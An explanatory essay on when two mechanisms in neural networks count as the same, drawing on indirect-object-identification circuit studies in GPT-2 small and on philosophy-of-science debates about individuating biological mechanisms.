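# Mechanism identity in mechanistic interpretability

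## What it means to ask whether two mechanisms are the same

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the internal mechanisms that produce it. A mechanism is, roughly, a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon. Philosophers of science disagree about the exact definition, and interpretability researchers also use the word in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to whatever organisation of a model's internal states and transformations produces a given behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a narrower sense, in which a mechanism is a function that turns some variables of a causal model into others. Mechanism identity is the question of when two mechanisms count as the same.

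Whether two mechanisms are the same matters in practice because interpretability findings come from particular models. A team that has worked out how one model refuses harmful requests might want to claim that the model's successor refuses in the same way, or that further training did not change the refusal mechanism. These claims are not definitely true or false until someone specifies what "the same" requires.

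Given the words "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a reader of English continues with "Mary". In this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), a model must pick whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, which preferred the correct name in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested GPT-2 small and five other models of the same architecture on the task, and all six scored between 98.9% and 99.8%. Judged by their answers, the six models are close to interchangeable, but they may or may not reach those answers by the same mechanism.

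### The parts of a transformer

All six models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. The network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and they don't change between inputs.

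The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part of the layer has made its addition. The stream at any depth is therefore the original encoding of the token plus the sum of everything that earlier parts wrote, and this is why researchers can ask what each part contributed.

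Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the current and earlier tokens and copying a transformed version of the information there. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all. An MLP, whose units are called neurons, transforms the information at each position separately. The network converts the residual stream at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

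A number called the random seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Five of the six models that He and colleagues tested share a training recipe and differ only in their seeds, so they are about as similar as separately trained networks usually get.

### Circuits and interventions

A network can be drawn as a graph, with its components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as the part responsible for a behaviour. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Its main pathway has three steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-Inhibition Heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to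 the output.

The evidence for a circuit comes from interventions. In an ablation, the experimenter switches off a component and observes how the behaviour changes. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, since later components may depend on the average output. They instead replaced each output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is which but keeps the grammar. When they ablated everything outside the circuit this way, the remaining heads kept 87% of the full model's margin between the two names.

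An interchange intervention is more specific. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and, partway through, overwrites some activations with their values from a different input, called the source or donor. Suppose the base sentence repeats "John", so the answer is "Mary", and the donor repeats "Mary", so the answer is "John". If swapping in the donor's activations for a few heads makes the model answer "John" on the base sentence, those heads carry the answer.

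He and his colleagues did this on 2,048 pairs of prompts, swapping heads at the last token, and looked for the smallest set of heads that transferred the donor's answer more than 90% of the time. In GPT-2 small, that set has three heads. In each of the other five models it has two, and only one pair of heads passes the 90% threshold.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a general score for such experiments. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, specifies which parts of the network correspond to which of its variables, and makes matching swaps in both. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score equals ordinary accuracy, so only pairs of different inputs add information. *Inducing Causal Structure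 for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example with four possible inputs and an algorithm with two internal variables. Each variable can be swapped for 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps in total. The network answers correctly on all four inputs, but its output differs from the algorithm's after six of the swaps, so it scores 26/32, or 81.25%.

The head counts are not enough to conclude that GPT-2 small solves IOI by a different mechanism. The count by He and colleagues covers the heads that deliver the answer at the last position and leaves out earlier stages of the circuit, such as the detection of the repeated name. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 small separately from the other five models, so the extra head may come from its training recipe. At a stricter threshold of 95%, some seed models need two heads and others need three, which is cleaner evidence that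 chance in training affects the count. Even so, a third head could mean a different mechanism or the same one spread over slightly more heads.

Circuits in different models can look more alike when we compare the roles of their heads than when we count the heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the IOI circuit replicates in a larger model, where all the components that Wang and colleagues described are also active, with minor differences. The replicated circuit has one active "negative" head, which pushes against whatever name it attends to, while GPT-2 small has two. Wang and colleagues found a weaker match in their own preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly influenced the output did not attend to the two names at all. Researchers could accept all these results and still disagree about whether the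 replicated circuit is the same circuit, depending on whether they compare roles or count heads.

### Three comparisons, and two kinds of sameness

People ask whether mechanisms are the same in at least three situations.

Sometimes researchers are comparing two descriptions of the same model. A circuit-finding algorithm may return different circuits when run twice on the same network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common method does this to a worrying degree, and proposes a procedure with much better agreement. Over 40 repeat runs on each of 100 image classes, the parts shared by two circuits made up on average 97.3% of the parts found in either. This is good evidence that the method is stable but weaker evidence that it is correct, since a method can make the same mistake every time. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also questions whether there is a fixed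 set of mechanisms to converge on, and ranks consistency across runs below faithfulness to what the network does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines the possibility of non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations pass every test applied to them.

When the two mechanisms are in different models, even the labels of their components give little help in deciding whether they are the same. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that a head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they have the same architecture and training data.

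Sometimes the two mechanisms being compared come from one model at two points in training. He and colleagues followed one of the seed models over the last 250,000 of its 400,000 training steps. At the 95% threshold, the number of heads it needed went from two to three and back to two, while its accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. It seems to us better to start by describing this as the success rate of the best pair of heads drifting below 95% and then recovering, rather than as the model changing its mechanism twice.

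These situations call for different kinds of sameness. Philosophers distinguish a token, which is one particular thing, from a type, which is a kind that many tokens can belong to. The word "banana" contains three tokens of one letter type, "a". Similarly, the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are three tokens of one type. Two separately trained models never share a token mechanism, so a claim that they use the same mechanism must be about types. When two descriptions are of one model, the question is whether they refer to the same token. Trott draws a related distinction between research that characterises a single model and research aimed at generalising across models; a list of heads may be enough for the first.

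We can ask whether a mechanism is still the same type after further training and whether it is still the same token, and the answers can differ. Training could shift a job onto other heads that do it in the same way, which would preserve the type but replace the token. A similar shift happens immediately, without further training, when Wang and colleagues ablate all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. The logit difference between the two names drops by only 5%, because other heads take over the copying. Of the eight strongest replacements, four closely resemble the heads they replace and four behave differently.

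What makes two mechanisms the same is a separate question from how anyone could detect that they are. Finite experiments cause errors of detection. He and colleagues simulated the common practice of estimating success rates on a batch of prompts and checking whether some set of heads clears the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure endorsed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. More data reduces such errors but doesn't help researchers choose between a 90% and a 95% threshold. He and colleagues had exact success rates for their whole set of prompt pairs, and the five seed models still come out alike at 90% and different at 95%, so someone has to decide which difference matters and why.

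### What an identity criterion has to do

An identity criterion is a rule for deciding when two mechanisms count as the same. The relation it defines must be reflexive (every mechanism is the same as itself), symmetric (if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A), and transitive (if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C). A relation with all three properties sorts mechanisms into classes that do not overlap.

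Some familiar relations in interpretability are not symmetric. A network can implement a simple algorithm without the algorithm implementing the network, so "implements" cannot be the identity relation, although "both implement this particular algorithm equally exactly" might be. Transitivity is harder to satisfy.

A criterion also has to be useful, so it can be neither too strict nor too loose. If sameness required identical weights in identically numbered heads, hardly any mechanism would recur, and there would be little to generalise about. Requiring only identical behaviour would mean that every network that solved a task had the same mechanism, so looking inside would be pointless. He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one step at a time) to track whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy,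 but the smallest set of units that carried the answer at the 90% threshold had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A purely behavioural criterion would ignore this variation and count all 30 mechanisms as the same.

Researchers often compare mechanisms with a similarity score and a cutoff, but scoring above the cutoff is not an identity relation, because A can match B and B can match C when A does not match C. For example, suppose we compare three directions in a plane, at 0, 20 and 40 degrees, by cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. With a cutoff of 0.9, the directions at 0 and 20 degrees match, as do those at 20 and 40 degrees, since $\cos 20^\circ \approx 0.94$. The directions at 0 and 40 degrees do not match, since $\cos 40^\circ \approx 0.77$.

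There are ways to repair this, each with a cost.

- One can declare anything connected by a chain of matches to be the same. Nine steps of 20 degrees then link a direction to its exact opposite, and the criterion has become so coarse that everything matches.
- One can cut the circle into fixed bins, say 0 to 25 degrees, 25 to 50, and so on. This does give an equivalence relation, but it separates directions at 24 and 26 degrees, whose cosine is above 0.99, and unites directions at 0 and 24 degrees, whose cosine is 0.91.
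- One can compare everything with a fixed reference. If the reference is the direction at 20 degrees, all three match it; if it is the direction at 0 degrees, one drops out. The verdict depends on the choice of reference.

The last repair resembles the approach of Geiger and colleagues, who count an algorithm as an approximate abstraction of a network if an agreement score reaches a chosen cutoff. This is a sensible way to grade an explanation of one network, but a poor way to establish that two networks share a mechanism. With a cutoff of 90%, two networks may each depart from the algorithm on a different tenth of the interventions, and so agree with each other on only 80%.

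A high similarity score can still be good evidence that two mechanisms are the same in some respect, provided that respect is specified independently of the score. The cutoff then serves as a rule for weighing the evidence.

The interpretability literature contains no agreed list of ways to specify it. Trott names five respects in which mechanisms might correspond: their function, their position in the network, when they develop in training, how they relate to other components, and where they lie in the space of weights. For the sake of order, one can also group the existing proposals into four families, whose names are convenient labels and not an established taxonomy:

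- Component identity is sameness of the heads, neurons or connections involved.
- Subspace identity is sameness of the activation directions that carry the computation, either literally or after some alignment of the two spaces.
- Structural identity is sameness of organisation once differences of mere description have been factored out, as when *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats two networks as sharing an interpretation if the same program is a valid abstraction of both.
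- Process identity is sameness of the sequence of states, either during a single computation or over the course of training.

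## How philosophers of science individuate mechanisms

Biologists also explain things by mechanisms, and a group of philosophers known as the new mechanists has tried to work out what a mechanism is and which parts belong to it. The group's best-known definition comes from Machamer, Darden and Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* describes this paper as drawing together the earlier strands of the movement.

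Entities are things such as receptors and ions, and activities are what they do, such as binding and diffusing. In chemical neurotransmission, one neuron releases molecules called neurotransmitters. These diffuse across the gap to the next neuron, bind to its receptors, and so change the voltage across its membrane.

Stuart Glennan had defined a mechanism for a behaviour differently in 1996, as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of its parts according to direct causal laws. Machamer and colleagues objected that such laws are rare in biology (for example, no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA) and that describing interactions leaves out how one stage produces the next. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen described a mechanism as parts and operations whose organised working is responsible for a phenomenon. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic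 Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, thinks these definitions differ more in language than in content.

Most of the new mechanists now accept a minimal characterisation of mechanisms, which Krickel's *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation* states as "entities and activities organized such that they bring about a certain phenomenon." This characterisation drops the earlier appeal to laws and the requirement that changes be regular. "Organized" covers where the entities are, the order and timing of their activities, and which entities act on which.

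A definition like this specifies what counts as a mechanism, but not when two mechanisms are the same. Machamer and colleagues come closer to a rule for sameness when they hold that scientists individuate mechanisms by their entities and activities, start and finish conditions, and functional roles. But they don't say what to do when these criteria conflict, and they allow that activities may differ in rate, duration and energy requirements, among other things. If every such difference counted, a synapse that released its neurotransmitter slightly more slowly than its neighbour would have a different mechanism.

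### Structures and sequences

Krickel points out that the new mechanists use "mechanism" for both a machine-like structure, which exists even when nothing is happening in it, and a causal sequence, in which several entities actually interact. She adopts the second use because the minimal characterisation of a mechanism requires activities, and a machine can be inactive. Kaiser concludes in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* that a stopped watch is therefore not a mechanism, although Glennan once counted watches and cells as mechanisms.

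Whether mechanisms are structures or sequences affects how many there are to compare. Suppose a neuron releases neurotransmitter on Monday and again on Tuesday. If mechanisms are structures, one token mechanism worked twice, but if they are sequences, there were two tokens, and the first ended on Monday. On the first view, the question of whether an ageing neuron still has the same release mechanism can be about a single token. On the second, it can only be about whether the later releases are of the same type as the earlier ones.

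Thinking of mechanisms as sequences also makes failure harder to describe. The neurotransmitter release mechanism fails more often than it succeeds, and the success rate of a single nerve terminal can change over time. If a sequence had to end in release to be an instance of the mechanism, the mechanism could never fail. Krickel concludes that some sequences are instances of the mechanism even though they do not end in release and may lack some of its characteristic steps. Something other than the outcome must therefore make them instances, and the minimal characterisation doesn't specify what.

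### Deciding which parts belong

Philosophers of science usually start with the phenomenon. A mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon, and its parts are whatever is relevant to that phenomenon. For example, most of a gecko's body is not part of its adhesion mechanism because it is not relevant to how the gecko sticks to walls.

This makes the identity of the mechanism depend on the identity of the phenomenon, which can also be unclear. Neuroscientists induce long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons, with several experimental protocols, and it is an open question whether they all produce the same phenomenon. Findings about a mechanism can also lead scientists to redescribe the phenomenon they set out to explain. Even when the phenomenon is settled, philosophers still need a criterion for which parts are relevant to it.

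One suggestion is to individuate mechanisms by natural boundaries, such as a cell membrane or an animal's skin. Kaiser objects that mechanisms often cross these boundaries. The mechanism for muscle contraction includes neurotransmitters outside the membrane of the muscle fibre, while many things inside the membrane have nothing to do with contraction. Being inside the boundary is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being part of the mechanism.

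Another option is to draw the edge of a mechanism where interactions become weak. Herbert Simon observed in 1962 that in many systems the parts interact more strongly and more often with each other than with their surroundings. But the strengths of different kinds of interaction are difficult to compare, and researchers would have to choose a threshold to suit their purposes. A strong interaction may also be irrelevant to the phenomenon. Kaiser thinks the criterion works better for populations and ecosystems than for the parts of mechanisms.

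Robustness here means that several independent kinds of device can detect the part. Checking for it is a good way to avoid mistaking an artefact of the microscope for a feature of the cell. Franklin-Hall objects that robustness doesn't determine how to divide the cell into parts. An electron micrograph records roughly how dense the material is in each region, and the scientist reading it decides which patches make up one part.

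The most widely discussed proposal is mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver developed in 2007 as an account of constitutive relevance. A part is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if its activity helps to make up the phenomenon, as opposed to causing it from outside. Suppose a system S does something (a muscle fibre contracts) and an entity X does something too (a store inside the fibre releases calcium). On Craver's account, X's activity belongs to the mechanism for S's behaviour if X is a part of S and two further conditions hold:

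- Some ideal intervention on X's activity would change S's behaviour. If an experimenter blocked the calcium release, for example, the fibre would contract differently or not at all.
- Some ideal intervention on S's behaviour would change X's activity. If the experimenter made the fibre contract by stimulating its nerve, the store would release calcium.

Each condition excludes something that the other would let in. In Franklin-Hall's example of a side effect, whenever neurotransmitter binds to a neuron, the membrane around the receptor vibrates slightly, with no further effects. Making the neuron respond would change the vibration, but stopping the vibration would not change the response, so the vibration fails the first condition. Cooling the surrounding fluid enough would stop the neuron from responding, but stimulating the neuron would barely change the fluid's temperature, so the temperature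 fails the second condition.

The second condition is harder to make sense of. It seems that one can intervene on a whole only by intervening on some of its parts, so any part would pass trivially, since changing the part is one way of changing the whole. Craver's answer is that intervening on the whole means setting its input conditions, as when the experimenter stimulates the nerve. This avoids the triviality, but the relation between the input and the part then looks much like ordinary causation, and several critics have argued that Craver's constitutive relevance is a kind of causal relevance. Craver and Bechtel, in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, hold that all sensible talk of wholes acting on their parts describes effects that a mechanism mediates, and that there is no special downward force to explain. It remains disputable whether the test separates constitution from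 causation.

Kaiser objects instead to the requirement that X be a part of S. If "part" means spatially inside, the requirement excludes the neurotransmitters outside the muscle fibre, which she counts as components. It also leaves out timing. Both problems look fixable, for instance by choosing a larger S, but that choice would need a justification that doesn't already assume what the parts are.

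Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, also finds fault with Craver's account and proposes a rival. His is one of the theories that borrow from J. L. Mackie the idea of an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, suppose a phenomenon $P$ occurs exactly when one of two combinations of factors is present:

$$P \leftrightarrow (A \wedge B \wedge C) \vee (D \wedge E).$$

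$A$, $B$ and $C$ are together sufficient for $P$, but $A$ alone is not, and neither are $B$ and $C$ without $A$. The combination is not necessary, because $D$ and $E$ together are also sufficient. $A$ is therefore an INUS condition for $P$, and the theory counts it as a component of one mechanism for $P$. The formula allows one phenomenon to have two mechanisms, an advantage that becomes important when we turn to types.

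The formula, however, describes only which conditions occur together. Suppose the membrane vibrates when and only when neurotransmitter binds. If binding and some remaining conditions are together sufficient for the neuron's response, then so are vibration and those same conditions, and the vibration is not redundant in that combination. The vibration therefore counts as an INUS condition even though it contributes nothing to the response. Kaiser raises this problem of mere correlates as a general objection to such theories. Mutual manipulability handles the case better because it depends on what would happen if someone stopped the vibration without changing the binding.

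### Dividing a neuron into quarters

All of these rules start with candidate parts and give a test for whether they are relevant. Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists have no adequate standard for choosing the candidates.

Her example is a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitter at one end when exposed to it at the other. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitter opens channels in the membrane at the receiving end, sodium ions enter, the change in voltage opens further channels along the cell, calcium ions enter at the far end, and vesicles release their contents. A second account divides the neuron into four chunks, each about a quarter of its length. Exposure changes the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on to the fourth, and the neuron releases neurotransmitter. This account is true, and it describes organised parts that affect one another in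 the right causal order, but it is nearly worthless as an explanation.

The quarter-neurons also pass the test of mutual manipulability, using either of the two interventions on a part that Franklin-Hall distinguishes. In the first, an experimenter changes the part's input and checks whether the output of the whole changes. In the second, which ablating an attention head resembles, the experimenter changes how the part responds to its input and checks whether the response of the whole changes. The test also requires that intervening on the whole changes the part, and exposing the whole neuron to neurotransmitter changes the output of every quarter. The test can exclude a side effect like the vibrating membrane, but it cannot distinguish a channel from an arbitrary chunk.

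Craver lists four criteria for a good part, which might provide the missing standard. A good part should be detectable by independent devices, be something scientists can manipulate to affect other things, exist in normal conditions and not only in contrived experiments, and have a stable cluster of properties. Franklin-Hall shows that quarter-neurons meet the first three. Scientists can measure their properties with ordinary equipment, a change to one quarter affects the next, and healthy neurons have quarters.

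Stability is more promising, but the degree of stability is hard to set.

- If some stability is enough, quarter-neurons have it.
- If good parts must be as stable as possible, the search ends with the basic constituents of physics. Proteins lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity, and no new mechanist wants to exclude proteins.
- A middle course is to require that the properties that matter for the behaviour be stable in whatever conditions the behaviour is. Channels meet this requirement. A quarter-neuron changes in some respect whenever anything inside it changes, which might seem to rule it out, but its disposition to pass the signal on is about as stable as the behaviour of the whole neuron.

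Franklin-Hall argues that rejecting "passing the signal on" as an artificial property of a quarter of a neuron requires an account of good properties, which the new mechanists don't have either.

Another answer is that good parts are the ones scientists in the field accept. Machamer and colleagues come close to this when they say that the lowest-level components in an explanation are those a research group takes to be unproblematic. Franklin-Hall compares this to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognise as a species. Acceptance by scientists may pick out the right parts, but it doesn't explain why they are right.

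Glennan's 1996 requirement that parts have some reality apart from their place in the mechanism may do better at excluding quarter-neurons. Kaiser illustrates this with ATPases, proteins that move ions across membranes. They occur in many mechanisms in different organisms and keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation. Quarter-neurons have no comparable existence outside neurons. Kaiser accepts that this kind of robustness is a common feature of components but doubts that it will succeed as a criterion. Using it to settle questions of identity also risks circularity, because to know that a part occurs in different mechanisms, one must already be able to tell when mechanisms are different.

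Whether two mechanisms count as the same can depend on how they are divided into parts. For example, two neurons might have different channel proteins in their membranes. A biologist who divides the neurons into molecules will find different parts, but one who divides each neuron into quarters will find four parts that pass along a change of state in the same order. Both descriptions are true, so a claim that two mechanisms have the same parts in the same organisation is incomplete until someone says what the parts are.

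The same gap affects the idea that an explanation should stay at the right level. The new mechanists generally want to explain a mechanism's behaviour by its immediate components, one level down, and not by atoms. But they need to say which pieces are components before they can say which components are immediate.

### When two mechanisms are of one type

Krickel asks two questions about types of mechanism. The first is which features of a mechanism are essential to its type. For example, are two mechanisms of the same type if they differ only in that one includes an additional entity and its activity? The same question arises for the third attention head that GPT-2 small needs for indirect object identification. The second question is how finely to describe types. "Transcription" covers many different molecular events, and a more detailed description would cover fewer of them.

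The simplest answer to the question about essential features is that only the phenomenon matters, so that two mechanisms share a type exactly when they produce the same phenomenon. Krickel rejects it with a short argument, which we can set out as follows:

1. Suppose that sharing a phenomenon is both necessary and sufficient for two mechanisms to share a type.
2. Multiple realisation occurs when two distinct types of mechanism bring about the same phenomenon.
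3. By the first premise, any two mechanisms that bring about the same phenomenon are of one type, so they can't belong to distinct types.
4. Multiple realisation would therefore be impossible.
5. But multiple realisation does seem possible, and an identity criterion should not exclude it by definition.
6. So the supposition in the first premise is false.

Her example is vision. Insect eyes are made of many small units called ommatidia, and other animals see without them. It is natural to say that the two groups do the same thing in different ways, which is true only if their mechanisms differ in type.

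A defender of the simple answer can reject the second premise and hold that a mechanism's type depends only on its causal powers, not on the parts that provide them. An insect and a human being would then have the same vision mechanism made of different parts, and philosophers could still call this multiple realisation. The position is consistent, but it does not allow mechanisms to differ in how they achieve a result, which is most of what biologists want to know when they ask about a mechanism.

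The vision example is also open to doubt, because it counts as one phenomenon with two mechanisms only because "vision" is such a broad description. If biologists described more precisely what an insect eye does, it might count as a different phenomenon from human sight, and then even the simple answer would separate the two mechanisms. Krickel accepts that whether something is a case of multiple realisation depends on how one individuates the types.

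She also describes the reverse situation, multifunctionality, in which one mechanism produces two phenomena. Cells normally copy their DNA once per division, but in re-replication they copy some of it again. Biologists Mazurczyk and Rybaczek, whom Krickel quotes, regard the mechanism as the same in both cases because the same proteins go through the same stages of assembly, licensing and firing. The surroundings differ, because the regulation of replication has broken down. If they are right, sameness of phenomenon is not necessary for sameness of mechanism, just as the insects suggest that it is not sufficient. But if the faulty regulation counts as part of the mechanism, the two mechanisms differ, so the example depends on where the mechanism ends.

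Krickel proposes using context to identify both multiple realisation, where different mechanisms produce the same phenomenon in different contexts, such as different animals, and multifunctionality, where one mechanism produces different results in different contexts. This works well enough for eyes but less well for another of her examples, the regulation of body temperature by sweating, shivering and raising hair. Shivering and hair-raising both happen in the same animal when it is cold, so context does not separate them. They could be two mechanisms for keeping warm or two parts of one mechanism, and the proposal gives no way to tell which.

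The new mechanists use the notion of a mechanism schema, an abstract description of a type of mechanism that scientists can fill in with known parts and activities. One might say that two token mechanisms share a type if they both fit the schema, even if they differ in detail. But two mechanisms that both fit a sparse schema may not both fit a more detailed one, and the notion of a schema provides no rule for choosing how much detail to include.

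The choice affects Krickel's own theory of explanation. She proposes that a type of mechanism explains a type of phenomenon if it brings about that phenomenon more often than it brings about any other, or if it is responsible for more instances of the phenomenon than any other mechanism is. If 40 of 100 cases of dizziness come from disorders of the inner ear, 25 from a sudden fall in blood pressure, 20 from heart problems and 15 from blocked arteries, the inner ear is the most common source. But the last three all reduce the supply of blood to the brain, and if we treat them as one mechanism, it accounts for 60 cases and the inner ear comes second. On the second half of Krickel's test, whether inner-ear disorders explain dizziness therefore depends on how we group the alternatives. Krickel accepts this sort of consequence. She writes that a satisfying analysis of how to individuate types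 "cannot be provided here", and she expects any such analysis to depend heavily on what researchers want to explain and what their methods allow them to investigate.

### How much depends on the investigator

Craver had argued for a similar conclusion in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009). He criticized the homeostatic property cluster view of natural kinds, which holds that the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. The view is attractive because it seems to base classification on facts about the world. If scientists disagree about whether a disorder is one kind or two, they can find out whether one mechanism or two sustain it.

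This procedure needs an independent way to count mechanisms, and Craver thinks there isn't one. Any two token mechanisms differ when described in complete detail, and even very different mechanisms look alike if the description is abstract enough. The mechanisms themselves don't determine the correct degree of abstraction, so people have to choose one that suits their problem. When two mechanisms have the same effect but different components, one can argue for lumping them together by their effect or for splitting them by their components. Craver concludes that convention unavoidably plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define kinds, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

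A researcher's purposes only partly determine whether two mechanisms count as the same. Suppose a pharmacologist wants a drug that blocks a channel found in insects but not in mammals, while a physiologist wants to know how nerve cells in general carry signals. The pharmacologist has good reason to separate two signalling mechanisms that the physiologist would group together. But once each has said which differences count, it is a matter of fact whether a given pair of cells differs in that way. Craver's argument is still a problem for anyone who hopes to settle a dispute between people with different purposes by asking whether the mechanisms are the same, since those purposes may lead them to disagree about that too.

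Bechtel went further in 2015, arguing that mechanisms with definite boundaries don't exist and that scientists impose the boundaries because this idealisation helps them construct explanations. Part of his evidence is that many biological processes have no characteristic timescale that would mark where they begin and end. Kaiser replies that if there is no fact about which entities belong to which mechanism, it is hard to see how mechanisms exist at all.

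She describes a more moderate realism, which she attributes to Glennan and, with some hesitation, to Craver. Scientists' interests influence which phenomenon they choose to study, but once they have specified it precisely enough, the world determines the boundary of its mechanism. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about boundaries, but it does not help with Franklin-Hall's problem. Her two accounts of the neuron explain the same capacity of the same cell, so specifying the phenomenon does not settle whether the parts are channels or quarter-neurons.

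## What interpretability researchers mean by a mechanism and by sameness

Philosophers of biology left open how to divide a system into parts and which differences between two systems to ignore. Interpretability researchers face the same choices, and they also use the word "mechanism" in several ways.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the label "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical use covers research that explains a network's outputs by causal mechanisms among its intermediate representations. The broad technical use covers any description of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. Some people apply the label to the whole field of AI interpretability, and others apply it to any work from one research community, so a paper can count as mechanistic because of who wrote it.

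Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of posts by researchers at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits in image classifiers from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. Researchers from the same project later compared their work to reverse engineering a compiled program. Reverse engineering starts with inspecting the parts, so Saphra and Wiegreffe think people may inevitably have come to apply the label to any inspection of a network's insides, with or without causal evidence.

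In the narrow sense, a mechanism is a function between variables of a causal model. Two functions are the same if they give the same output for every input, but whether two networks have the same mechanism also depends on which variables we include. Suppose one network computes $2(a+b)$ by adding its inputs and doubling the sum, while another doubles each input and then adds. They have the same mechanism if the only variables are the inputs and the output, but different mechanisms if intermediate results also count, because no intermediate variable in the second network holds $a+b$. The narrow definition requires intermediate representations but doesn't specify which ones.

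Some researchers go further and require a complete causal pathway from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field, including the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Zadie Smith" and "Zadie" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "Smith", which helps the model predict "Smith" again. The end-to-end definition also requires an explanation of how the network detects the repetition and how attending to the earlier "Smith" leads to the prediction. Two networks with matching induction heads therefore share only part of a mechanism under this definition, although they share a whole one under the looser definition.

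Barez and colleagues use a broader definition, in which a mechanism can also consist of features, which are structures in activation space, such as directions, that correspond to concepts. They still require interventions as evidence before they call an analysis mechanistic. But their definition gives no obvious rule for deciding whether two mechanisms are the same, because an arrangement of activations is not a function that we can compare input by input.

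Interpretability researchers treat a circuit as a description of a mechanism, so two different circuits can describe the same mechanism. Some researchers look for a set of components that reproduces the model's performance on a whole dataset, while others trace how features interact on a single query. These two kinds of circuit correspond roughly to a distinction in the philosophy of biology between standing structures and one-off causal sequences. A mismatch between a dataset-level circuit and a single-query circuit is therefore weak evidence of two mechanisms.

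### One word for several quantities

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different estimands and intervention classes in different papers. An estimand is the quantity that would answer a researcher's question if computed exactly. An intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to estimate the effect of a change.

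Their main example is refusal. Let $y$ be whether a model refuses a prompt and $h$ its internal representation at some layer. Three questions about them are easy to confuse:

- Does $h$ predict refusal, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$? A yes means only that refusal is decodable from this layer. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both $h$ and the refusal.
- Does replacing $h$ with some other value $\tilde h$ change how often the model refuses, so that $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$? A yes means that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new kinds of prompt.
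- On one particular prompt that tricked the model into complying, what change to $h$ would have made it refuse? An answer applies to that one run of the model.

Suppose one team decodes refusal from the tenth layer of one model, and another team induces refusal by changing the tenth layer of a second model. Both might report finding the refusal mechanism at layer ten. Their results are compatible with the two models working in the same way but can't establish that they do, because decoding tests whether a layer contains information about refusal, whereas intervening tests whether changing the layer causes refusal.

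Even with the right question, evidence usually narrows the explanations down to a set of hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart using the available interactions with the model. Joshi and colleagues call this set an equivalence class. They compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. You can't tell the filings apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but you can with a magnet.

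Joshi and colleagues discuss hypotheses about one model, but we could extend their idea to say that two mechanisms are the same if no test in some fixed set distinguishes them. If the tests have exact outcomes, this relation has the right logical form for an identity criterion. Its weakness is that the verdict depends on which tests are in the set. For example, the two filings would count as the same unless the set included a test with a magnet.

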